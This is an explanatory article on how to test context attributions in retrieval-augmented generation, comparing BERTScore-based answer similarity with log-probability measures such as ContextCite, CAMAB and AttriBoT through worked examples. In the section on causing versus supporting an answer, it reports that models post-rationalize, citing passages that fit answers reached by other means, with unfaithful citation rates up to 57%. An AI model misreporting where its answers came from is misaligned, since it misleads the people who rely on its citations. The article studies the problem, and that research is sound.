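# Can BERTScore and other answer-similarity measures validate attributions?

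## What an attribution claims and how answer similarity came to test it

In work on language models, attribution means tracing an answer back to the parts of the input that led the model to give it. The problem comes up most often with retrieval-augmented generation, where a search system fetches passages relevant to a user's question and the model writes its answer with those passages in the prompt. Someone who relies on the answer may want to know which passage it came from, and a developer who finds a mistake wants to know whether the model misread a passage or made something up. An attribution method either scores every segment of the input (a sentence, a passage, or a whole document) or picks out a few segments as responsible.

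*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) uses a question about how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out. Suppose the search returns the four sentences below, the model answers "He was 25 years old", and an attribution method gives the made-up scores on the right.

| | Retrieved sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Harrison was born on 25 February 1943. | 2.4 |
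| B | *Wonderwall Music*, his first solo album, came out in November 1968. | 2.1 |
| C | He became famous as lead guitarist of the Beatles. | 0.2 |
| D | He died on 29 November 2001. | 0.0 |

These scores amount to a claim that the model worked out the age from A and B and barely used C and D. That claim could easily be false. Harrison's biography is widely available online, so a large model may have learned the fact in training and might have written the same "25" with no sentences in the prompt.

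Anyone running the model can record every number in its computation, but no entry in that record identifies which sentence mattered. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats the decision process as not directly observable, so researchers have to use proxies, each with its own assumptions. Asking people does not help much either. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that a person who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation, and that for similar reasons nobody can write an answer key for explanations. Researchers can build artificial cases in which they know the source in advance, but they have no answer key for an ordinary question like the one about Harrison.

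Even the model's behaviour is hard to interpret. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a documentation passage that correctly states that a certain command works in version 1.x of the software library pandas. The passage supports the model's answer, but it may get a score near zero because a model that learned the fact in training gives the same answer without it. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned the information. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) states more generally that the field "has no reliable way to verify" whether retrieved text governs what a model writes.

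### Causing an answer and supporting it

"A good attribution" can mean two things, and Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave them the names now in use in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A corroborative attribution points to a source that supports the answer by containing the same words, a paraphrase of them, or something from which the answer follows. A contributive attribution points to a source that influenced whether the model produced the answer. Corroboration does not depend on the model, since the same sources would support the same answer if a different model wrote it. Contribution depends on what one particular model would have done without the source.

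Worledge and colleagues defined contribution for training data, so their counterfactual is a model trained without the document in question. They also saw that "would have done something different" needs a precise definition. In their example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. One option is to measure how the model's loss on that answer (a quantity based on its probability) changes when the document is left out of training. The other is to compare the two models' answers. If the model trained without the document answers "at least 3,000 kilometers", the document contributed, because the original claim doesn't follow from the new answer. If it answers "3,475,000 meters", the document did not contribute, because the answer means the same thing in different units. The loss can change a lot in that second case too.

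Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, extended contributive attribution from training data to the prompt, where testing it takes far less computation because a sentence can be deleted and the model rerun without retraining. They also explain why contributive and corroborative attributions can differ. Suppose the model misreads 1968 in sentence B as 1969 and answers "26". Nothing in the prompt supports 26, so a corroborative method should return no source, while a contributive method should point to B, which is what a developer needs to see. The reverse mismatch is post-rationalization, in which a model cites a passage that fits an answer it reached by other means. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, report unfaithful citations at rates of up to 57%. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization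 in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing method and put the figure at about one in seven on Wikipedia-based questions.

The literature uses "attribution" both for corroboration and for claims about what led the model to its answer. Rashkin and colleagues use it for corroboration. They call a statement *s* attributable to a passage *P* if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to *P*, *s*". By that test, "25" is attributable to A and B together, whatever the model did with them. It is less confusing to call this relation "support" and keep "attribution" for claims about what led the model to its answer.

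An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the output, and its plausibility is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

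Support is a relation between a passage and a claim, while plausibility is a relation between an explanation and its reader. In practice the two tend to occur together. Most readers would accept A and B as the explanation of "25" because A and B imply it, so a wrong attribution is hard to spot by eye.

The remaining way to check an attribution is by experiment. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the tests that the field settled on, known as erasure. An attribution is a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others, so a researcher can test it by removing parts. In a removal test, also called comprehensiveness, the researcher deletes the top-ranked segments and measures how much the answer or its probability changes. In a keep-only test, also called sufficiency, the researcher keeps only those segments and measures how well the original answer is preserved. For Harrison, that means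 running the model once with only C and D and once with only A and B. Both tests depend on a measure of how much an answer has changed.

### Getting a number out of a text

The effect of removing words is easy to measure for a classifier. A model that labels film reviews as positive or negative gives its chosen label a probability, and the researcher records how much that probability falls. LIME and SHAP, the standard attribution methods of this kind, perturb the input many times and need a single number back each time, but a language model returns a sentence or a page of text.

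Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, dealt with this by introducing scalarizers, functions that turn an output text into one number. When the model's probabilities are available, their scalarizer is the average log-probability of the original answer. Many commercial models return only text, so for those they generate a new answer from the perturbed input and compute its similarity to the original. They tried several similarity measures, including the cosine between embeddings of the two full texts, a score from a model trained to detect whether one text implies another, and BERTScore. They also used these functions for testing, for example by plotting how far BERTScore falls as more of the top-ranked text is removed. BERTScore therefore came into attribution partly as a substitute for model probabilities that were unavailable.

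### How BERTScore works

BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed, takes two texts, a reference *x* and a candidate *x̂*, and proceeds as follows.

1. Split both texts into tokens (words or pieces of words) and run each text through a pretrained encoder such as BERT. The encoder gives every token a contextual embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it, so that "bank" in a sentence about rivers gets a different vector from "bank" in a sentence about loans.
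2. Compute the cosine similarity between every reference token and every candidate token.
3. Match greedily: pair each token with the most similar token in the other text, whether or not some other token already has the same partner.
4. Average the best matches, once over the reference tokens (recall) and once over the candidate tokens (precision), and combine the two averages into F1.

If the reference has *m* tokens and the candidate has *n*, and *s*ᵢⱼ stands for the cosine similarity between reference token *i* and candidate token *j*, the formulas are

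$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{1 \le j \le n} s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{1 \le i \le m} s_{ij}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Take a reference of two tokens and a candidate of three, with these cosines:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reference 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Recall averages the largest value in each row, giving (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. Precision averages the largest value in each column, giving (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.73. F1 is about 0.79. The third candidate token has no good counterpart, so it pairs with Reference 2, which Candidate 2 has already matched. This lowers precision but doesn't change recall. Exchanging the two texts swaps precision and recall and leaves F1 unchanged. Zhang and colleagues add an optional weighting that makes rare words count more, and an optional rescaling,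 since raw scores occupy only a narrow part of the possible range.

Zhang and colleagues built BERTScore to score machine-generated text against text written by people, mainly in translation and image captioning. Older metrics such as BLEU count shared word sequences and misjudge paraphrases. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". To check their metric, Zhang and colleagues compared its scores with human judgments of translation quality. System averages of F1 correlated with the human ratings at 0.999 across 16 German-to-English systems and at 0.499 across five Turkish-to-English systems. In a test of attributions, the reference is usually the model's own earlier answer, and the score is meant to measure how much that answer changed when a sentence was deleted from the input, which is quite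 different from the translation quality that the human raters judged.

### The log-probability drop

The main alternative needs no second answer. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns each possible next token a probability. For a question *Q*, a context *C* and an answer *R* made up of tokens *r*₁ to *r*_T, the log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the *k* highest-scoring segments, which leaves a context *C*₋ₖ, and define the log-probability drop as

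$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C_{-k}, Q), \qquad \log p(R \mid C, Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(r_t \mid C, Q, r_1,\dots,r_{t-1}).$$

Both terms are calculated for the original answer. If a ten-token answer has a log-probability of −2 with all four sentences in place and −8 without A and B, the drop is 6, meaning the answer is about 400 times less probable (e⁶ ≈ 403). The drop is negative when the deleted text was making the answer less likely. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) divides the drop by the number of tokens, which would turn the 6 into 0.6, so the figures in the two papers are on different scales.

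### Four uses of BERTScore

BERTScore has four roles in this literature, and a sentence like "we evaluated attribution with BERTScore" could refer to nearly any of them.

| Use | Text to be scored | Compared with | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal test | Answer generated without the top-ranked segments | Original answer | Lower |
| Keep-only test | Answer generated from the top-ranked segments alone | Original answer | Higher |
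| Answer quality | The model's answer | Reference answer written or approved by people | Higher |
| Support | A claim in the answer | The passage cited for it | Higher |

Pan and colleagues ran the removal test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. They deleted the three sentences that their method ranked highest and had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer again. The new answers had an average BERTScore of 0.421 against the originals, compared with 0.741 when the ranking was random. A low score shows at most that deleting those sentences from that prompt changed what the model wrote. It does not show whether the substance changed, because BERTScore does not measure that reliably. A high score is even weaker evidence, since the model may have drawn the same information from another segment or from memory.

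The keep-only test could at most establish that the chosen segments are enough for the model to produce something close to its original answer. *SelfCite* (2025) runs a test of this form with probabilities in place of text similarity, measuring whether a statement stays probable when only the cited sentences remain. In either version the result means little unless someone also checks what the model does with no context. Trinh and colleagues build that check in, although they count correct answers instead of comparing texts. They take the accuracy gained from the top-ranked segments alone and divide it by the accuracy gained from the full context:

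$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{top-}k\text{ only}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{no context}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full context}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{no context}}}.$$

A model that gets 40% of questions right with no context, 80% with all of it and 70% with the selected segments has a utility of (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75. If the 40% were not subtracted, the segments would get credit for questions the model can answer without context. The same precaution would work for BERTScore, using the similarity score of an answer generated with an empty context as the baseline.

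Comparing an answer with a human-approved reference is the use closest to what Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore for. It can show that the answer resembles a good one, but it doesn't directly test where the answer came from. The model that misread 1968 as 1969 gave a wrong age, but an attribution that traces that age to sentence B is still right. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve correct labels, because an explanation has to account for a model's errors as well as its successes. Answer quality and faithfulness do get confused. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cut prompts down to the segments with high attribution scores, regenerated the answers and found that question answering improved on several benchmarks. This is a good reason to prune prompts, but any filter that kept the relevant sentences might improve answers as much, whether or not its scores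 were faithful.

The support comparison scores a sentence of the answer against the passage cited for it, without rerunning the model. A high score can indicate at most that the passage supports the sentence. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested BERTScore on this task against human labels. It used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. BERTScore reached 0.91 on LFQA (long-form answers), 0.69 on AttributedQA (short claims) and 0.60 on VitaminC (short, edited claims).

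## The case for comparing answers before and after removing text

An attribution implies a prediction about what happens when text is removed. If sentences A and B led the model to say that Harrison was 25, the model should answer differently without them, and deleting C and D should make little difference. The removal and keep-only tests check that prediction. People who act on attributions already depend on such predictions. For example, a developer who traces a wrong answer to an outdated document will delete the document and expect the answer to change, and the attribution is no help if the answer stays the same.

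Cohen-Wang and colleagues compare methods on this basis, preferring the one whose top segments cause the larger drop in log-probability when removed. They also use a more demanding test, the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well attribution scores predict the effects of deleting random sets of segments. Both measures rely on probabilities, while comparing answers applies the same logic to the text the model writes.

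### How the two tests work

1. Run the model on its full input and save the original answer.
2. Fix a number *k* in advance and take the *k* segments with the highest attribution scores.
3. For the removal test, delete those *k* segments together, leave everything else in place, and generate a new answer.
4. For the keep-only test, delete all the other segments and generate an answer from the *k* that remain.
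5. Score each new answer against the original with BERTScore or another similarity measure.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with *k* segments chosen at random.

If *C* is the context, *E* the selected segments, *R* the original answer and *f* the model, the two results are

$$\text{removal} = \mathrm{sim}\big(f(C \setminus E),\, R\big), \qquad \text{keep-only} = \mathrm{sim}\big(f(E),\, R\big).$$

A good attribution should give a low first number and a high second one. The random run provides a baseline, because a model may reword its answer after any edit to the prompt and a similarity of 0.6 therefore means little on its own. If random deletions also give 0.6, the attribution has done no better than chance.

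*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark for text classifiers that uses both tests to measure the change in the probability of the predicted class. If a classifier gives its label a probability of 0.90 with the full text, 0.30 without the selected words and 0.85 with only those words, the removal score is 0.60 and the keep-only score is 0.05. In ERASER, a smaller keep-only score is better. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) adapts both tests to generated text. The method generates one answer without the selected text and another with only that text, scores how well each preserves a chosen sentence of the original answer, and subtracts the removal score from the keep-only score.

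Step 3 deletes the segments together because deleting them one at a time can miss text that matters. *XPROMPT* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt asking for a story about a doctor and his patient. If only "doctor" is deleted, the model can guess it from "patient", and vice versa, so each word looks unimportant by itself. They point out that a one-at-a-time method would pick "his" as the most important word. Deleting "doctor" and "patient" together removes both clues.

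The removal and keep-only tests catch different mistakes. Suppose that in some runs the search also returns a sentence E, "Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out", and consider four bad attributions.

| Situation | Attribution | Answer after removal | Answer from the attributed text alone | Which test exposes the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs both A and B | A only | Changes | Changes | Keep-only |
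| The model can use E, or A and B | E only | Still 25 | Still 25 | Removal |
| The model already knows the age | C only | Still 25 | Still 25 | Removal |
| The model needs both A and B | A, B, C and D | Changes | Still 25 | Neither |

In the first row, the attribution is incomplete. Deleting A is enough to spoil the answer, so the removal test gives a good result, but the model can't work out an age from a birth date alone. In the second row, the attribution leaves out another way to reach the same answer, which shows up only when E is removed. The third row needs a no-context baseline alongside the keep-only test.

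*SelfCite* provides some evidence that using both tests selects better citations than using either alone. In its system, a language model writes up to ten candidate citations for each statement and keeps the one with the best score. The score can come from a removal test, a keep-only test or the sum of the two, all measured in log-probabilities. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o judged whether the chosen sentences supported each statement. The combined precision and recall score (F1) was 64.1 with no selection, 66.6 with the removal score, 67.0 with the keep-only score and 68.8 with both. Because GPT-4o was judging support, these figures are only indirect evidence about faithfulness, but they suggest that each test contributes information that the other lacks.

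Neither test detects the padded attribution in the last row of the table. A method that selected every sentence would get a perfect keep-only result, and the removal test would delete the whole context. *SelfCite* addresses this by discarding candidates longer than 384 tokens, unless they are a single sentence. Without the limit, the average citation grew from 93 to 122 tokens and precision on HotpotQA fell from 81.0 to 79.3. DeYoung and colleagues chose *k* to match the average length of the passages that people marked in each dataset. Results for two methods are comparable only if the methods select about the same amount of text.

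### Testing without human labels

Nobody has to mark the right sentences before running these tests. That saves money, and it also avoids mistaking plausibility for faithfulness.

The explanation that agrees better with human labels can have much less bearing on a model's prediction. DeYoung and colleagues found this when they compared attention weights (numbers inside the network that determine how much each word contributes at a given step) with LIME on MultiRC, a set of reading questions whose answers depend on several sentences. Attention agreed better with the words people had marked, scoring 0.244 against 0.208 for LIME and 0.186 for random scores. But deleting the words LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.213 on average, while deleting those with the most attention lowered it by only 0.036, hardly more than the 0.029 for random words. DeYoung and colleagues still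 call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question and offer their two tests as a starting point.

### When the provider returns only text

Many people who need attributions use someone else's model through an API, so what they can measure depends on what the provider returns. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a contributor says to expect the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" from models in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* says more generally that the available parameters differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

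A developer in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, partly got round this by setting the reasoning effort to "none", which let them get log-probabilities from both models. But a model that answers without reasoning may use its context differently from one that reasons first, so an attribution tested with reasoning off may not hold with it on.

The log-probability drop also requires the probability of the original answer under the shortened prompt. An API that reports probabilities only for newly generated tokens is not enough, because the model may now write a different answer. Comparing answers requires only sending a prompt and reading the reply, which every user can do. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used BERTScore and other similarity measures as stand-ins for when these probabilities are unavailable.

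Rezaee and colleagues show that text-only tests can distinguish facts selected by an attribution method from randomly chosen ones. They had Llama-3.1-8B write short biographies from lists of facts about people, then regenerate the text from either the selected facts alone or all the other facts. Their main measure was a separate model's estimate of whether the new biography implied the original sentence. With a version of LIME that uses only generated text, the score was 0.659 for the selected facts alone and 0.529 for the rest. For randomly chosen facts the order reversed, at 0.408 and 0.652. The 0.529 is still high given that the selected facts were removed, which Rezaee and colleagues explain by the model's ability to write plausible text from memory.

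Comparing answers would have some appeal even if every provider disclosed probabilities, because users see only the answers. Suppose deleting sentence B lowers the probability of "25" from 0.95 to 0.60. If the model always writes its most probable answer, the user reads "25" in both cases. A company deciding whether to drop a document from its search index mainly wants to know which of its customers' answers would change, and comparing the original and regenerated answers measures this directly. Someone studying how the model used B may still care about the fall from 0.95 to 0.60, so the better measure depends partly on who wants the attribution.

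### CAMAB and its metrics

Pan and colleagues provide the fullest example of answer comparison. Their method, CAMAB (Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit), aims to reduce the number of model calls needed to perturb a long context. A context of 40 sentences has about a trillion subsets, and they allow 40 calls. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler divides a limited number of plays between trying new slot machines, whose payouts are unknown, and returning to good ones. In CAMAB, each sentence is a machine, and each call plays several at once.

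The payout, or reward, *V*(*S*) for a subset *S* of the sentences is the original answer's average log-probability per token when the model sees only *S*. CAMAB assumes that the sentences contribute to it additively:

$$V(S) \;\approx\; w_0 + \sum_{j \in S} w_j .$$

Here *w*₀ is a baseline for the model with no context, and each sentence present adds a fixed contribution *w*ⱼ. These contributions become the attribution scores. CAMAB estimates them by linear Thompson sampling:

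1. Begin with a normal distribution for every weight, with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Draw a random value for each weight from its current distribution.
3. Run the model with just the sentences whose drawn values are positive, and record the reward.
4. Update the distributions by Bayesian linear regression, treating the noise in each reward as having variance σ² = 0.01.
5. After 40 calls, rank the sentences by the means of their weights.

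If **x** is a vector with a 1 for the baseline and for each sentence included, and *v* is the observed reward, the update in step 4 is

$$B \leftarrow B + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^{\top}, \qquad \mathbf{f} \leftarrow \mathbf{f} + \frac{v}{\sigma^2}\mathbf{x}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\mu} = B^{-1}\mathbf{f},$$

where **μ** contains the new means and *B* is the precision matrix, which grows as evidence accumulates. Three calls on the Harrison question, with made-up rewards, show what this does.

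| Call | Sentences sent | Reward | Baseline estimate | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | −0.3 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | B | −1.5 | −0.74 | 1.17 | −0.74 |
| 3 | A | −1.6 | −2.67 | 1.11 | 1.21 |

The first call cannot separate the effects of A, B and the baseline, so the algorithm divides the result equally among them. The second shows that the answer becomes much less probable without A, and A's estimate jumps. B's estimate is still low because the algorithm has not yet run the model without B. For the next call, A's drawn value is almost certain to be positive, while B's is positive only about one time in seven, so the model will probably run without B. That happens in the third call, and B's estimate rises. The random draws keep the algorithm from settling too early on its first estimates, although Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it can still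 reach a poor solution when the rewards are noisy.

The additive assumption is weak when sentences can replace each other, as "doctor" and "patient" do. Pan and colleagues argue that the precision matrix captures such interactions implicitly. In one HotpotQA example, after 200 calls, the strongest correlations link sentences on the same sub-topic, with one pair at 0.18. But the update to *B* depends only on which sentences went into each prompt, not on the reward *v*. The rewards affect the matrix only by influencing which subsets are chosen later, so a correlation in it is at best indirect evidence of an interaction.

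Pan and colleagues compare CAMAB with SHAP, ContextCite and random scoring. SHAP estimates each sentence's average contribution across subsets, using the same reward and number of calls as CAMAB. ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, deletes 40 random sets of sentences and fits a sparse linear model to the results. It needs the model's full output distribution, so Pan and colleagues ran it on their own server and the others through commercial APIs.

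They then run the removal test with *k* set to 1, 3 and 5, and score it by both the log-probability drop per token and BERTScore. Their appendix calls the second metric "BERTScore Consistency", which is slightly confusing because a lower score is better. They do not run a keep-only test, so an attribution that left out a necessary sentence could still score well.

### What the results establish

These results are for Llama-3.1-8B with the top five sentences removed and a budget of 40 calls. CNN/DailyMail is a set of news articles to summarise, and TyDi QA is a set of questions answerable from Wikipedia.

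| Dataset | Metric | CAMAB | SHAP | ContextCite | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | BERTScore (lower is better) | 0.407 | 0.453 | 0.496 | 0.703 |
| HotpotQA | Log-probability drop (higher is better) | 0.717 | 0.648 | 0.632 | 0.103 |
| CNN/DailyMail | BERTScore | 0.405 | 0.406 | 0.459 | 0.601 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Log-probability drop | 1.129 | 1.041 | 1.025 | 0.389 |
| TyDi QA | BERTScore | 0.345 | 0.368 | 0.442 | 0.566 |
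| TyDi QA | Log-probability drop | 0.893 | 0.872 | 0.631 | 0.373 |

All three methods find text that matters far more than randomly chosen text. On HotpotQA, a drop of 0.717 means that a typical token of the original answer became about half as probable (e^−0.717 ≈ 0.49), while random deletions reduced its probability by about 10%. The regenerated answers were also less similar to the original, with a BERTScore of 0.407 after CAMAB's deletions and 0.703 after random ones. Every method beats random selection on every dataset, at every *k*, with both metrics, and again with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. This would be hard to explain if the attribution scores were unrelated to the model's behaviour.

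BERTScore is the less circular of the two metrics. CAMAB uses its 40 calls to learn how deletions change the log-probability of the original answer, and the log-probability drop measures that same quantity again. SHAP learns from the same reward, and ContextCite from a closely related one. None of the three methods uses the answers that the model generates after deletions, so BERTScore is closer to an independent check, though evaluating with it still involves deleting text, as the methods do. Rezaee and colleagues similarly avoid token-probability metrics when comparing their method with methods that have access to the model's internals, arguing that these metrics unfairly favour methods fitted to them.

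The results are much weaker evidence about which of two close methods is better. CAMAB beats SHAP by 0.046 on HotpotQA but by only 0.001 on CNN/DailyMail, where SHAP leads by 0.002 when three sentences are removed instead of five. The order of SHAP and ContextCite depends on the budget. On HotpotQA with five sentences removed, ContextCite has the better (lower) BERTScore at 20 calls, 0.527 against 0.562, but SHAP has the better score at 40. The ranking of methods also differs between the two metrics in a few places.

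Pan and colleagues give no error bars, and they report 10,000 questions per dataset in the main text but 1,000 in the appendix. An appendix table labelled as covering 1,000 samples repeats the HotpotQA figures for CAMAB and SHAP from the main results, which suggests that the smaller number is right. A tenfold smaller sample makes the uncertainty of an average about three times as large. If BERTScore had a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions (a guess, since they don't report it), the difference between two independent averages over 1,000 questions would have a standard error of about 0.013. The HotpotQA gap between CAMAB and SHAP would then be too large to attribute to chance, and the CNN/DailyMail gap would be far too small to interpret. Even if a gap of 0.046 isn't due to chance, it could come from a few more answers with different facts or from many answers with slightly different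 wording.

Pan and colleagues also ran a check that involves no deletion. In HotpotQA, people have marked the sentences that support each answer. On 200 questions, CAMAB's top-ranked sentence was one of the marked sentences 78.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for SHAP and 5.5% for random scores. Both methods again did far better than chance, and the difference of 20 questions between them is some evidence for CAMAB over SHAP. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 1 to 19 percentage points. The marks show which sentences support the answer, so they can't establish which ones the model used. Pan and colleagues didn't include ContextCite in this check, so their case for preferring CAMAB to ContextCite rests on the removal tests alone.

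## The case for measuring the model's own probabilities instead

A decoding rule turns a language model's next-token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while sampling picks one at random, weighted by probability. A regenerated answer is therefore one outcome from a distribution of possible answers. On the view presented here, BERTScore should remain a fallback for models whose probabilities are unavailable.

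Suppose that deleting sentence B, which gives the album's release date, changes the probabilities for Harrison's age like this:

| Answer | With all four sentences | Without B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 26 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Greedy decoding gives "25" both times, so BERTScore takes its highest value and the removal test shows no effect. But the log-probability of "25" drops by ln(0.90/0.50) ≈ 0.59, and if the model samples its answers, it gets the age wrong half the time after the removal instead of one time in ten.

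A small effect can also look large. If a deletion lowers the probability of "25" from 0.45 to 0.40 and raises that of "24" from 0.43 to 0.48, greedy decoding switches to the wrong age. Whether the text changes depends on how close the two probabilities were to begin with, as well as on how much the deleted sentence mattered.

A researcher could estimate the distribution by generating many answers, but estimating a probability near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05 takes 100 answers for every version of the prompt. Sampling is impractical for longer answers. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, and a few hundred samples would almost certainly not include it. The researcher can instead supply the answer and compute its probability directly in one pass through the model. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*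 (2026) uses sampling only to choose which response to explain. It takes the most frequent of 500 sampled responses, then feeds that response's tokens through the model and records their log-probabilities.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that rescoring the original answer tests something different from generating a new one. If an attribution is meant to explain a particular answer, the test should rescore that answer under the changed prompt.

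### How ContextCite works

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) fits a simple model that predicts the probability of the original answer based on which sentences are in the prompt.

1. Split the context into *d* sentences and hold the original answer fixed.
2. Pick a random subset of the sentences, including each one with probability ½. Record the choice as a vector *v*, with 1 for a kept sentence and 0 for a deleted one.
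3. Give the model the shortened prompt followed by the original answer, and record *f*(*v*), the probability of the whole answer.
4. Convert *f*(*v*) to a logit, *g*(*v*) = log[*f*(*v*) / (1 − *f*(*v*))].
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are *n* subsets. As few as 32 can be enough.
6. Fit a linear model to the results, and use its weights as the attribution scores.

The logit is there because a probability cannot go above 1, whereas a sum of weights can. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and 0.9 has a logit of about 2.2. Step 6 uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights:

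$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(g(v_j) - b - \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_{ji}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|.$$

Here *v*ⱼᵢ is 1 if the *j*th subset includes sentence *i*, *w*ᵢ is that sentence's score, and λ, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues set to 0.01, controls the penalty. The penalty pushes most scores to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a typical statement depends on only a few sentences, and it lets the method use fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a 98-sentence context about the weather in Antarctica. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer's probability, and the effect of deleting both was about the sum of their separate effects. CAMAB fits a similar additive model but picks its subsets adaptively.

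Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when many sentences contain the same information, because the answer would change only if all of them were missing. They suggest holding back a few random deletions and checking whether the scores predict their effects.

### Predicting the effects of random deletions

That check is the linear datamodeling score, the second of ContextCite's two tests. The first, the top-*k* log-probability drop, tests only the scores of the highest-ranked sentences. For the second, the researcher deletes random sets of sentences and predicts the effect of each deletion by adding up the scores of the sentences that remain. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities of the original answer.

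Take the Harrison scores from the first section (A 2.4, B 2.1, C 0.2, D 0.0) and five invented deletions:

| Sentences kept | Predicted (sum of scores) | Actual probability of "25" | Predicted rank | Actual rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4.7 | 0.93 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A, B, D | 4.5 | 0.95 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 2.6 | 0.30 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| B, D | 2.1 | 0.35 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
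| C, D | 0.2 | 0.10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With *m* deletions and rank differences δ, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum \delta^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8.$$

The scores are in roughly the right order, with errors only between near-ties. If an attribution method had swapped the scores of A and C, the squared differences would add up to 22 and the correlation would be −0.1.

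Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on up to 1,000 examples each from HotpotQA, TyDi QA and CNN/DailyMail. With 32 deletions per answer, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative they tried. One alternative used text similarity to produce attributions rather than to test them, ranking sentences by how similar their embeddings were to the answer's. Trinh and colleagues later used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and measured linear datamodeling scores for ContextCite of 0.97 on TyDi QA, 0.94 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.87 on HotpotQA.

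### Leave-one-out attribution and its shortcuts

The most direct use of probabilities is leave-one-out attribution, which deletes each segment in turn and scores it by the resulting drop in log-probability. A context of 100 sentences takes 100 extra passes through the model, so *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) approximates these scores with three main shortcuts.

- **Caching.** Two prompts that begin with the same text require the same computation up to the point where they diverge, so AttriBoT stores and reuses it. This should halve the work, and in practice made it about 1.6 times faster.
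- **Working down from paragraphs.** AttriBoT first deletes whole paragraphs, then tests individual sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. On HotpotQA, the effect of deleting a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' separate effects.
- **A smaller model.** A small model from the same family scores the large model's answer. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation with its own leave-one-out scores was 0.94 with an 8-billion-parameter stand-in and 0.88 with a 1-billion-parameter one.

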